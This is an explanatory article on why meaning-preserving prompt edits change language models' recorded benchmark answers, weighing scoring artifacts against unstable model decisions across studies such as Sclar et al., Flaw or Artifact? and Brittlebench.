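# Why harmless prompt edits change a language model's answers: unstable decisions or formatting effects

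## From prompt to recorded answer: where a change can enter

A large language model is a program that continues text. People ask it questions by writing a prompt, and researchers grade it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known correct answers. A *meaning-preserving edit* changes the prompt but leaves the question and its correct answer the same. Examples include a typo, a doubled space, options numbered 1 to 4 instead of lettered A to D, or a rewording of the question. *Prompt sensitivity* is the tendency of a model's recorded answers to change after such edits. A *flip* is a change in the recorded answer, or in whether that answer counts as correct, between two versions of one prompt.

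Researchers agree that harmless prompt edits can flip a model's recorded answer, but they disagree about what a flip shows. The model's decisions may depend on incidental details of spelling and layout, in which case a benchmark score is a poor guide to how the model will serve someone who types differently. Or the model may give the same answer in different words, which the program that reads its output then misreads. In that case, the benchmark needs fixing rather than the model.

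The best-known figures in the dispute come from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they varied only the prompt's layout (separators, spacing, capital letters and the style of list numbering). Each prompt also included one or five solved examples, whose choice and order they held fixed. For every task they sampled ten layouts and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. In one task, adding a single space after each double colon raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8%. The effect persisted with larger models, more solved examples and extra training in following instructions. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's commercial model of the time, had a median gap of 6.4 points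 over a much larger set of layouts, and a gap of 56 points on its worst task.

Those models are now outdated, and the 76-point figure shouldn't be applied to current ones. But *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) still measured losses of several points on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from the most damaging word-level edits.

### How a prompt becomes a recorded answer

Before a prompt reaches the model, a tokenizer divides it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An edit that a reader barely notices can change how the text is divided. In *perturber*, a description of an IBM tool for making such edits, Tran (2026) gives examples of edits that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. One doubled a space, which lengthened the token sequence, and another swapped two easily confused words, which left the length unchanged.

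*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes how a language model turns tokens into probabilities. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer updates every vector using the tokens to its left. A token's vector at a given layer is called a *hidden state*. From the last token's final hidden state, the model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

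Under *greedy decoding*, the model outputs the most probable token. Under *sampling*, it draws a token at random, choosing more probable tokens more often. Either way, the model adds the new token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

Suppose the logits for the letters A, B, C and D are 3.6, 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Softmax over these four letters gives B a probability of about 57% and A about 38%. Greedy decoding outputs B every time, while sampling outputs A in roughly 38 runs out of 100, even with no edit to the prompt. The *margin*, the gap between the logits of the preferred answer and the runner-up, is 0.4. An edit that lowers B's logit by 0.3 and raises A's by 0.2 makes A the greedy answer. If the margin were 4, the greedy answer would still be B after the same edit.

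The output is then scored by the benchmark's *harness*, the software and settings that present the questions and score the answers. Some harnesses use *likelihood scoring*, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and takes the highest, without the model writing a reply. Others let the model write a reply and then search the text, for instance by checking whether it begins with the expected answer. Sclar and colleagues used both methods, but for GPT-3.5 they had to rely on the written text because they could not see the full logits. A more recent option is an *LLM judge*, a second language model that checks whether the reply means the same as the correct answer.

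A multiple-choice question passes through four stages. The model represents the question, settles on an answer (the *decision*), and puts that answer into a letter or words (the *expression*), and then a program records the result (the *scoring*). These stages help locate where a change entered, but a real network need not have four matching parts. Only scoring is clearly separate from the other stages. Decision and expression run through the same layers, and a model that reasons in writing before it answers repeats the first three stages many times, since everything it writes becomes part of its own input.

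### One typo at four stages

Suppose a model is asked "Which planet has the most mass?" with the options A, Saturn; B, Jupiter; C, Neptune; D, Earth. The model writes "B", the program records B, and the answer counts as correct. Then someone mistypes "mass" as "mas". Readers would still understand the question, and Jupiter is still the right answer, but the program records A. The table lists four ways the program could have come to record A.

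| Where the typo takes effect | What happens | What the model writes | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | The hidden states come to carry a question about which planet has the most moons, to which Saturn is the right answer | "A" | A |
| Decision | The hidden states still carry the question about mass, but Saturn's score edges past Jupiter's | "A" | A |
| Expression | The model settles on Jupiter and attaches the wrong letter to it | "A" | A |
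| Scoring | The model settles on Jupiter and names the right letter, but the program takes the first capital letter that stands alone | "A gas giant, Jupiter: option B" | A |

The recorded answer is the same in every row, and accuracy falls by the same amount. Someone who reads the full reply will notice the scoring failure because the reply names Jupiter. The other rows end in a single letter, so reading the replies can't tell those rows apart.

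Asking for the planet's name instead of its letter would help with the expression failure, since the model would then write "Jupiter". But this is also a prompt edit and may have other effects. It also would not distinguish a changed question from a changed decision, because both end in "Saturn". To distinguish them, a researcher has to look at the hidden states or ask the model other questions that depend on the same reading.

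A total score can even hide the fact that answers changed. Tran found that one edit, swapping easily confused words, changed around fifty answers on each model but left accuracy almost unchanged, because it corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

### Three accounts, and chance

The *scoring account* holds that the model's answer stays the same and only the recorded mark changes. Its main proponents, Hua, Tang and colleagues, argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that rigid scoring marks right answers wrong and so exaggerates prompt sensitivity. There was already a hint of this in 2023 data from Sclar and colleagues, who measured how often the smallest possible layout changes, such as one different separator, came with a difference in accuracy of at least five points. The figure was 24% when the program checked the beginning of the written reply and 11% when it ranked the options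 by probability. Ranking more than halved the figure but did not bring it to zero. Ranking is also an imperfect measure of the model's decision, because it forces a choice among the listed options when the model might have written something else.

On the *output-mapping account*, the model represents the question the same way in both versions but turns that representation into a different answer. This account includes both the decision row and the expression row of the table.

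The *representation-shift account* places the change earliest: the edit alters how the model represents the question itself. Liu and Chu offer a mathematical version. They start from an image classifier, which pulls pictures of the same class together as it processes them for much of its depth, and then show that language models tend to do the opposite with prompts of the same meaning. In Llama3.2-3B, a small open model, the distance between the hidden states of two such prompts grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. They connect that distance to the output with an inequality:

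|Δ log *p*| ≤ ‖∇ log *p*‖ · ‖Δ*h*‖

The left side is the change in the log probability of the correct answer. The right side combines how steeply that log probability changes with the hidden state and the distance between the two prompts' hidden states. If the right side were tiny, the two prompts would have to give nearly the same output. Liu and Chu find that it is not tiny and that it grows through the layers.

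This seems to me a weaker result than it looks at first.

The right-hand side is an upper bound, so a large value allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one. The inequality also relies on an approximation that holds when the two hidden states are close together, so it becomes less reliable as they move apart. All the models in the experiments had four billion parameters or fewer.

The distance an edit moves the hidden states cannot by itself establish the representation-shift account, because these states encode wording and layout along with meaning, so any edit changes them. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier on the final hidden states of LLaMA-2-7B, and it identified which of ten layouts a prompt had used with at least 98% accuracy on all 31 tasks they analysed. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that rewrites with the same meaning strongly changed the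 geometry of a model's internal states, sometimes more than edits that did change the meaning. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, note that two rewrites can both move the hidden states a long way while only one of them changes the answer. Defenders of the account therefore have to show that the part of the state that moved is the part that carries the question.

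Chance is a fourth possibility. Under sampling, two runs of an identical prompt can differ, so if two versions of a prompt are each run once and the answers differ, the edit may not be the cause. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses deterministic decoding to rule this out. Commercial models accessed over the internet may still vary slightly from run to run. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat their estimate of the variation due to prompts as an upper bound.

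Nothing obliges one account to cover every flip. A single benchmark run could contain all four kinds.

Output mapping does not fit well into either of the categories people often use in this dispute, brittle decisions and mere formatting. In the expression row, the model selected the right planet, so its decision was not brittle. But a user who asked for a letter and acted on it received a wrong answer, so the effect was more than formatting. In the decision row, the answer itself changed, but the model's understanding of the question did not. Readers who care about what the model delivers will count both cases as instability, while those interested in its understanding may count both as effects of format. More data will not settle that disagreement, because it is about what to call "the model's answer".

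### What makes an edit harmless

All of this assumes that the edit did not change the question's meaning. If it did, a different answer may be correct.

The safest edits come from rules that allow only harmless changes. Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar of prompt layouts and counted two layouts as equivalent only if the same rules produced them with the same field names, so "Passage:" could become "PASSAGE:" but not "Text:". Romanou and colleagues use a broader test, which accepts an edit if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt keeps all the information needed to find it. Of the edits they checked, 99.8% met this condition. Two prompts that are equivalent to a person under this test can still reach the model as very different tokens.

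Keeping the meaning fixed is harder with paraphrases, since rewording can change it unintentionally. Faghih and colleagues call this "meaning drift" and try to filter it out. After one model writes the paraphrases, a program discards those that share too many words with the original. An LLM judge then checks that both versions ask for the same information, and a separate classifier checks that each version implies the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs, and agreement that both questions asked the same thing ranged from 92% to 98%, depending on the benchmark.

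Tran measured how often each type of edit preserved the prompt's meaning, again using an LLM judge. Formatting changes preserved it in every case. Word-level edits such as typos and synonyms did so in 74% of cases, and the average across all edits that the tool classifies as natural and meaning-preserving was 67%. That average is low partly because it includes edits that prepend a persona or an emotional remark, which the judge rated as changing the message. The judge may also make mistakes, since it accepted as equivalent a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

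Even a small share of faulty paraphrases matters, because flips are often uncommon too. In *SPENCE* (2026), annotators compared 300 paraphrases of database questions with their originals and judged more than 85% equivalent, so up to 15% lost or changed part of the meaning. If answers flipped between correct and incorrect on a tenth of such pairs, the faulty paraphrases could in principle account for every flip. However, the share of faithful paraphrases did not vary systematically with how much their sentence structure differed from the original, so a trend across paraphrases can be sound even though a single flip is weak evidence.

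An AI screen approved 707 of the 746 rewrites that Hu and colleagues generated and rejected 18 for changing the meaning. The rest were ungrammatical or uncertain. Hu and colleagues describe the 707 as rewrites that passed a screen, not as certified equivalents.

Measuring how similar two prompts are is a poor substitute for checking that they require the same task. "At least three" and "at most three" are worded similarly but have different meanings. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies prompts that instruct one model to grade another, started with similarity scores and then had three annotators judge whether two prompts required the same task.

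An edit that preserves a question's logical content may still change what the question conveys. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) compared questions that use negative adjectives ("Is it incorrect that...?") with logically equivalent questions that use "not" ("Is it not correct that...?"). Accuracy differed between the two forms by as much as 64 points. But in ordinary English, "Is it not probable that...?" tends to suggest that the answer is yes. A model that says yes has made a logical error, but it has also picked up on that suggestion.

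Instructions can change the task more openly. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked models how two sentences relate, using instructions that drew attention to support, to contradiction or to missing information. The models' labels changed even though the sentences stayed the same. Because the instructions differed in emphasis, it would be odd to count those changes as sensitivity to harmless edits.

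People's answers are not perfectly stable either. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites the long-standing survey finding that people can answer equivalent wordings of a question differently, and reports a similar effect in models. Restructuring the clauses of one labelling prompt shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while substituting synonyms made no significant difference. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) compared people and models directly. Changing the set of labels or its format affected both, but typos and a reversed label order affected people less than models. Those two edits are therefore better tests of a weakness specific to models.

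Some items have no settled answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that a model's labels generally vary more from prompt to prompt on texts where human coders also disagree, though the strength and even the direction of the relationship differ between models. When careful readers disagree about how to label a text, a change in the model's label may reflect the text's ambiguity, and testing whether the model kept the correct answer tells us little.

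## Rescoring the same models with different methods

The scoring account is the easiest explanation of prompt sensitivity to test, because a researcher can save a model's replies and score them again. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The model answered each problem once, and Verma scored the saved replies with three programs. Accuracy was 90.4% when the program took the last number in the reply, 87.9% when it required a number after a row of hash signs, and 54.6% when it looked for certain phrases or an equals sign.

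The replies were identical in all three cases, so the scoring method alone can change measured accuracy by 36 points. But scoring can explain the effect of a prompt edit only if the edit changes the form of the replies and the scoring method handles one form better than the other. How likely that is depends on the method.

### Likelihood scoring and competing wordings

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a multiple-choice test of higher mathematics, sets out likelihood scoring in full. The harness gives the model a question, attaches one of the options, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of that option in turn. It then adds up the logarithms:

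log P(option | question) = log p(token 1 | question) + log p(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

The harness repeats this for every option and records the one with the highest total. Each extra token can only lower the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so many harnesses divide the total by the number of tokens. CompMath-MCQ scores open models by likelihood and closed models by their written replies, because these probabilities are not available for closed models. Differences in score between the two groups therefore partly reflect the scoring method.

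Likelihood scoring can also go wrong because it measures the probability of specific wording, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a man who wants to submerge himself in water, with the options coffee cup, whirlpool bath, cup and puddle. A language model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is not an option, leaving little for the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath". "Puddle" can then score highest even though the model's most likely answer was a bath. In another of their examples, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first if the option reads "U.S. of A."

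Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing out how common each wording is:

score(option) = P(option | question) / P(option | neutral stem)

The neutral stem is a short phrase such as "the answer is:" with no question before it. The ratio measures how much the question raised the probability of the option. On OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% with plain likelihood to 58.0%. But on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, the same model scored 53.5% with the correction and 77.2% with division by length.

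To check that competing wordings were the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in a benchmark of causes and effects. In the original version, the model chooses whether "The bar closed because" should continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, the researchers prompt the model with each candidate cause and measure the probability of the same continuation, "the bar closed", so no wordings compete. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the log probability from about −16 to −20 in the original direction. In the reversed direction, it stayed at about −12.

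That example is convincing, but the overall scores are less so. If competition were the main reason plain likelihood scored lower, reversing the questions should have raised its accuracy to match the corrected score. For the largest GPT-3, plain likelihood's accuracy instead fell from 85.2% on the original questions to 83.6% on the reversed ones, while the corrected score was 89.2%. In one of the GPT-2 models, accuracy did rise as expected, from 69.0% to 73.0%. Reversing a question also changes its wording, so the two versions may not be equally hard.

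*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition cannot change the recorded answer when the probability outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose the top option has a probability of 55%, the runner-up has 25%, and all other strings share 20%. Even if all of those strings were other ways of saying the runner-up, its total would be only 45%.

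*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) finds that the problem persists in small recent models. It scores several paraphrases of each option and keeps the best score for each. Some wrong answers then become right, because awkward wording had lowered the correct option's score. Other answers go from right to wrong, because the correct option had won only through wording that happened to score well. Likelihood scoring with a single wording can therefore overestimate a model's knowledge as well as underestimate it. If a prompt edit makes a different wording of the same answer more likely, the ranking of the listed options may also change.

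### First tokens and written answers

First-token scoring is a shortcut for questions with lettered options. The harness compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply and records the most probable one. Wording no longer matters, because the options are single letters. But the method assumes that the model would start its reply with one of these letters.

Two papers from 2024 tested that assumption on chat models. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared six open models' first-token answers with their written replies. On MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions, the rate of disagreement ranged from 9% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51% for Llama2-7B. On survey questions about public issues, it reached 66%. Some replies opened with "Sure", and others were refusals. Llama2-7B refused every question in the "moral scenarios" section of MMLU, but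 the first-token method still recorded a letter for each. Telling the models to begin with a single letter reduced the mismatch in most of them but did not eliminate it.

Wang and colleagues added a dummy example to show the layout, with the line "Answer: C" under options that had no content. Under the first-token method, Llama2-70B's answer was then C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a plain instruction. The model's written answers were spread more evenly over the options, so looking only at first tokens would have overestimated how much the example changed the answers.

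In a follow-up paper, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked whether written answers are also steadier than first-token answers when the prompt changes. They altered each MMLU question four times and measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero if all the answers agree and rises as they spread out. With misspelt questions, Gemma-7B's entropy was 0.60 for first-token answers and 0.40 for written answers. Mistral-7B's figures were 0.32 and 0.34, so reading the text did not make its answers steadier. The models differ in this way because the two methods disagreed 57% of the time for Gemma and only 10% for Mistral.

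Written answers were steadier than first tokens on most of these models, but they still varied. An average entropy of 0.40 would result if the four answers split three to one on half the questions and agreed on the rest. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because the misspellings were heavy. In one example, "psychological principle best" became "polhagcoiyscl pinrplcie bset", which would slow a human reader too.

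Newer models more reliably begin their replies with a letter when asked, but the first-token problem persists. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a short note and a multiple-choice question, and asked how many out of 100 readers of the note would get the question right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, but the quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D. On Qwen3-4B, the most probable first token was an answer letter in 118 of 120 cases, so the model started by answering the quoted question. The harness still returned a forecast because it compared only the five permitted numbers, which typically had a combined probability of about one in a quadrillion.

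Across three Qwen3 models, the resulting forecasts were no better than chance at separating questions a reader got right from those it got wrong. They became better than chance when Guo and colleagues supplied the opening of the reply ("Out of 100 such readers, about"). Deleting the quoted instruction stopped the Qwen3 models from opening with a letter. Guo and colleagues suggest adding up the probability on the permitted options before trusting such a score. If the total is below one half, the model is more likely to write something else.

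The same check would be useful in studies of prompt sensitivity. An edit that makes a model open with "The answer is" instead of a bare letter would change a first-token score even if the final answer stayed the same.

### Pattern matching and LLM judges

After the model writes a reply, the harness usually finds the answer in it with a regular expression, or regex, a rule for matching text such as "take the letter that follows 'answer is'". It then compares the result with the correct answer.

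A scoring method can find an answer only if the reply contains one, and harnesses cap the length of replies. When Verma capped Qwen3-8B's replies at eight tokens on GSM8K, accuracy was 0.08%, because every reply ended before the model finished working out the answer. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 93.2%. A prompt edit that leads a model to write a longer explanation can push the answer past a tight cap.

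Even when a reply contains an answer, the extraction rule may miss it or pick up the wrong text. *ABCD* (2026) finds that on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, the main pattern matches about 98% of replies from most models but only 70% to 80% from two DeepSeek models. When earlier attempts to extract an answer fail, the benchmark's original code accepts the last free-standing capital letter from A to J, so it can mistake the English word "I" for an answer.

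Even a correctly extracted answer can fail the comparison with the reference, for example when a program treats "2.00" and "2$" as different. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured extraction and comparison failures separately for 36 open models on 15 tasks, always asking for the form "Final answer: [answer]". On open-ended mathematics, more than 60% of replies from Llama-3 70B did not follow this form. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B almost always followed it, yet regex scoring lowered its accuracy by 24 points, nearly all at the comparison stage, which dropped it about 18 places in the ranking. Gemma-3 4B lost no accuracy and rose six places.

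An LLM judge avoids rigid matching, but its accuracy depends on the judge model and the task. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues checked several judges against labels from a larger model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen-3 14B judged 99.1% of replies correctly, compared with 89.0% for the regex and 50.2% for the much smaller Qwen-3 0.6B. The 14B judge was less accurate when the task was to find an answer in a passage, scoring 81.1% on one such benchmark.

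Judges also make errors in a particular direction. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) first used an LLM judge to score a multilingual version of MMLU, but went back to matching letters after a human check showed that the judge was marking wrong answers as correct. If a judge tends to accept whatever it reads, accuracy will look steady across prompts even when the model's answers change.

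The judge also has its own prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* compared verdicts from judge prompts with nearly the same wording. Agreement ranged from 0.0 to 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no single prompt was best across datasets. These results may not fully apply to a judge that is given the correct answer, because comparing a reply with a known answer is a narrower task than grading in general. Still, a researcher who uses a judge to measure prompt sensitivity should keep the judge's instructions fixed and have people check a sample of the verdicts.

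Many harnesses now combine scoring methods. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tries a set of patterns on multiple-choice replies and sends only the unmatched ones to a judge. It excludes replies that neither method can read, which other benchmarks would mark wrong. This keeps a model from losing marks for its formatting, but it can also raise the score if the unreadable replies are mostly to difficult questions. Many models also kept giving the same valid synonym, which showed the developers that their list of accepted answers was incomplete.

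### The main test of the scoring account

Hua and colleagues measured how much prompt sensitivity disappears under a better scoring method. They tested four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. The multiple-choice templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the labels on the options and the form of reply they requested. Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding for every model and scored the results with both conventional rules and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

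The largest contrast was on ARC-Challenge. With likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judge scored the answers, its mean accuracy was 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same result.

Hua and colleagues also asked whether the models ranked in the same order under different templates. For every pair of templates, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the average correlations, along with a human check on one model per benchmark, described in the next part of this section.

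| Benchmark | Models compared | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates (human check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
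| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 7 | none | 0.81 | 88% |

Older models showed the same pattern. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02 and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%. Hua and colleagues conclude that the high sensitivity reported for older models was also largely due to scoring, rather than a real weakness that newer models fixed.

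This is strong evidence that conventional scoring can create enormous swings. How much of the improvement comes from the judge is less clear.

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the comparison changed both how the harness obtained an answer and how it read one. The conventional method ranked the listed options by likelihood without the model writing anything, while the judge read a written reply. Under some templates, accuracy was 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the likelihoods carried almost no information about the model's choice. One template specifies the reply "I have chosen option [choice]". If the harness compared bare options at the point where the model was about to write "I", it would have run into the failure that Guo and colleagues describe. A simple letter extractor applied to the written replies might have removed most of the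 variation without a judge.

NarrativeQA gives a cleaner comparison because both methods score written answers. The conventional score counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years". Replacing it with a judge raised the rank correlation from 0.59 (0.40 in the paper's text) to 0.87, which favours the scoring explanation. On MATH, where the conventional program already recognises equivalent formulas, using a judge made no difference.

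The rank correlations are also coarse. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, and a single pair of templates can't give a value in between unless models tie. Under the judge, Llama-3.1 and Ministral were less than one point apart on ARC-Challenge, and each model's accuracy varied by about one point between templates, so they could easily swap places without any important change in either model. Adding more models can also make the order look steadier. On GPQA, the judge's correlation is 0.90 for all seven models but 0.50 for the four that conventional scoring covers, probably because the commercial models stay ahead of the open ones under every template. The fair comparison uses those four models, where the correlation is 0.15 under conventional scoring and 0.50 under the judge, which is still not a stable ranking.

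### Stable accuracy and stable answers

Standard deviations and rankings both depend on total accuracy, and a total can stay the same while the answers behind it change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two templates and gets 80 right each time:

| | Right under template 2 | Wrong under template 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right under template 1** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Wrong under template 1** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
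| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is unchanged, but 20 questions flipped between right and wrong. If *b* questions go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, the number of correct answers changes by *c* − *b*, while *b* + *c* questions flip. At 80% accuracy, as many as 40 questions in 100 could flip without changing the total. The table also omits changes from one wrong option to another, which may have happened on several of the ten questions the model got wrong both times.

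Adding more templates does not expose the problem as long as the flips are scattered. Take a benchmark of 1,000 questions on which the model is always right or always wrong about 860, and imagine that a coin toss decides each of the other 140 afresh under every template. The standard deviation of accuracy would be

√(140 × ½ × ½) / 1,000 ≈ 0.006

That is about the same as the standard deviation of 0.005 that Hua and colleagues measured for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. With a standard deviation this small, no template can be much worse than the others, but the answers to one question in seven could still change between templates.

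In the human check, three students marked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The replies came from Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice sets and GPT-4.1-mini for the rest. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 was either right under every template or wrong under every template for 86% of questions. That share was 73% over all six benchmarks and 52% on GPQA, where almost half the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

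These figures seem to count at least partly against robustness, although Hua and colleagues offer them as further support for it. Correctness changed on 27% of the questions, and rigid scoring cannot be the reason, because people had read the replies.

The 27% may overstate how often rewording changed the answers, though. A question counts as unstable if even one of its 12 marks differs. If the students' majority verdict were wrong on 1% of replies, independently each time, those errors alone would make about 11% of questions count as unstable. On MATH, the templates came with different solved examples, which is a larger change than rewording. Some of GPT-4.1-mini's changes may also be run-to-run variation. But the figure leaves out every question on which a model moved from one wrong answer to another, so fewer than 73% may have had the same answer throughout.

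Most pairs of templates still agreed on most questions. A person using one of these models would rarely notice a difference on easy questions, but differences were common on difficult ones. The scoring method explains Gemma-2's drop to 25% under some templates much better than it explains the changes that remained on GPQA after people read the answers.

In Tran's result on confused words, around fifty answers changed but accuracy stayed almost the same, which is a measured example of the cancellation in the table. Cancellation also means that when *Brittlebench* reports that an edit lowers a current model's score by several points, the loss gives only the minimum number of flipped answers, and the real number may be higher.

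### A grid of 26 harness settings

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) avoided the problem with totals by recording whether each individual answer was right under many settings. Twelve open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the same 3,679 four-option questions under 26 configurations. In 24 of these, which combined four prompt formats with six orders of the options, the model wrote an answer. The other two used likelihood scoring. Decoding was greedy throughout.

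Gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89% depending on the configuration. On average, 85% of a model's correct answers under the standard configuration became wrong under at least one other. No model got more than 21.5% right under all 26 configurations.

Parupudi then varied one choice at a time. Under the standard configuration, the models got about 75% of questions right on average. They got 60% right under every order of the options, 40% under every prompt format, and only 31% under both written answers and likelihood scoring. Changing the scoring method caused the largest drop in nine of the 12 models, even though it involved just three configurations and so gave the models the fewest chances to answer wrongly.

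This is weaker evidence for the scoring account than it appears, because the prompts also differ. The written-answer prompts list the four options. Both likelihood prompts contain only the question followed by "Answer:", and the harness then measures how probable each option is as a continuation, so the model never sees the options together. A question that begins "Which of the following" appears without its list, and an option such as "none of the above" has nothing to refer to.

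This part of the grid compares two tasks. In one, the model picks from a list. In the other, the harness selects the option that best continues an open question, which brings back the competition between wordings that Holtzman and colleagues described. The switch would not count as harmless under the test that Romanou and colleagues apply to prompt edits, because the prompt no longer holds all the information needed to find the correct answer. Parupudi acknowledges that a single family of scorers produces much of the effect and that a reader who rejects likelihood scoring for chat models could drop those two configurations.

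The 24 written-answer configurations do not have this flaw, but they mix changed answers with unreadable ones. Replies stop after eight tokens, and the harness marks a reply as wrong if it contains no recognisable label. To find a letter, the harness capitalises the reply and looks for a standalone A, B, C or D, so the article "a" in a wordy reply can be counted as option A. Gemma4-31b scored 88% when the options had plain letters, but no model scored above 63% when they had numbers. Some of that drop may come from replies that the harness could not read. Parupudi recorded how often this happened for each question and leaves separating those cases from wrong answers to future work.

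Another comparison suggests that the details of each method matter more than the choice between them. In the grid, likelihood scoring dropped Gemma4-31b from first place to ninth or tenth. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found the opposite for a Gemma-4 model, which scored 86.6% when the harness ranked the options by probability and 45.7% when it parsed a written answer. In the same audit, Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by probability and 85.9% by written answer. A researcher could make either model look better by choosing the method, so a finding that likelihood or generation is more reliable may not carry over to a harness with different prompts and a different parser.

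## Harmless edits counted question by question

The counterpart to rescoring is to edit the prompt while keeping the questions and scoring fixed, then compare the answers question by question. The broadest recent example is *Brittlebench*, which Romanou and colleagues posted in March 2026 and revised in October. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and also tested two of the open models on programming and school mathematics.

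### Four kinds of edit

*Brittlebench* groups its edits by the part of the prompt they change. Word-level edits add typos, split or merge words, insert runs of spaces, or delete common words such as "of". Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional remark or an explanatory rewording. GPT-4o writes the paraphrases by changing the question's vocabulary, changing its sentence structure, or rewriting it freely.

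Some of these edits are heavy. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo.

To check whether the edits had damaged the questions, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 compare 2,400 pairs of original and edited questions, covering the four edits most likely to do damage (typos, deleted words, merged words and split words). GPT-5 flagged five pairs and judged the other 99.8% intact. In those five, the edit had damaged something essential, such as the phrase "greater than" or a small word linking two quantities. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 94% of it. Since GPT-5 flagged so few pairs, most of the disagreements were probably cases where a person saw a problem and it didn't. The true share of damaged questions could therefore be a few per cent, enough to explain part of a drop of several points.

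The table shows each model's accuracy without edits and the percentage points it lost under the most damaging edit of each kind. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and the prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Accuracy without edits | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
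| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
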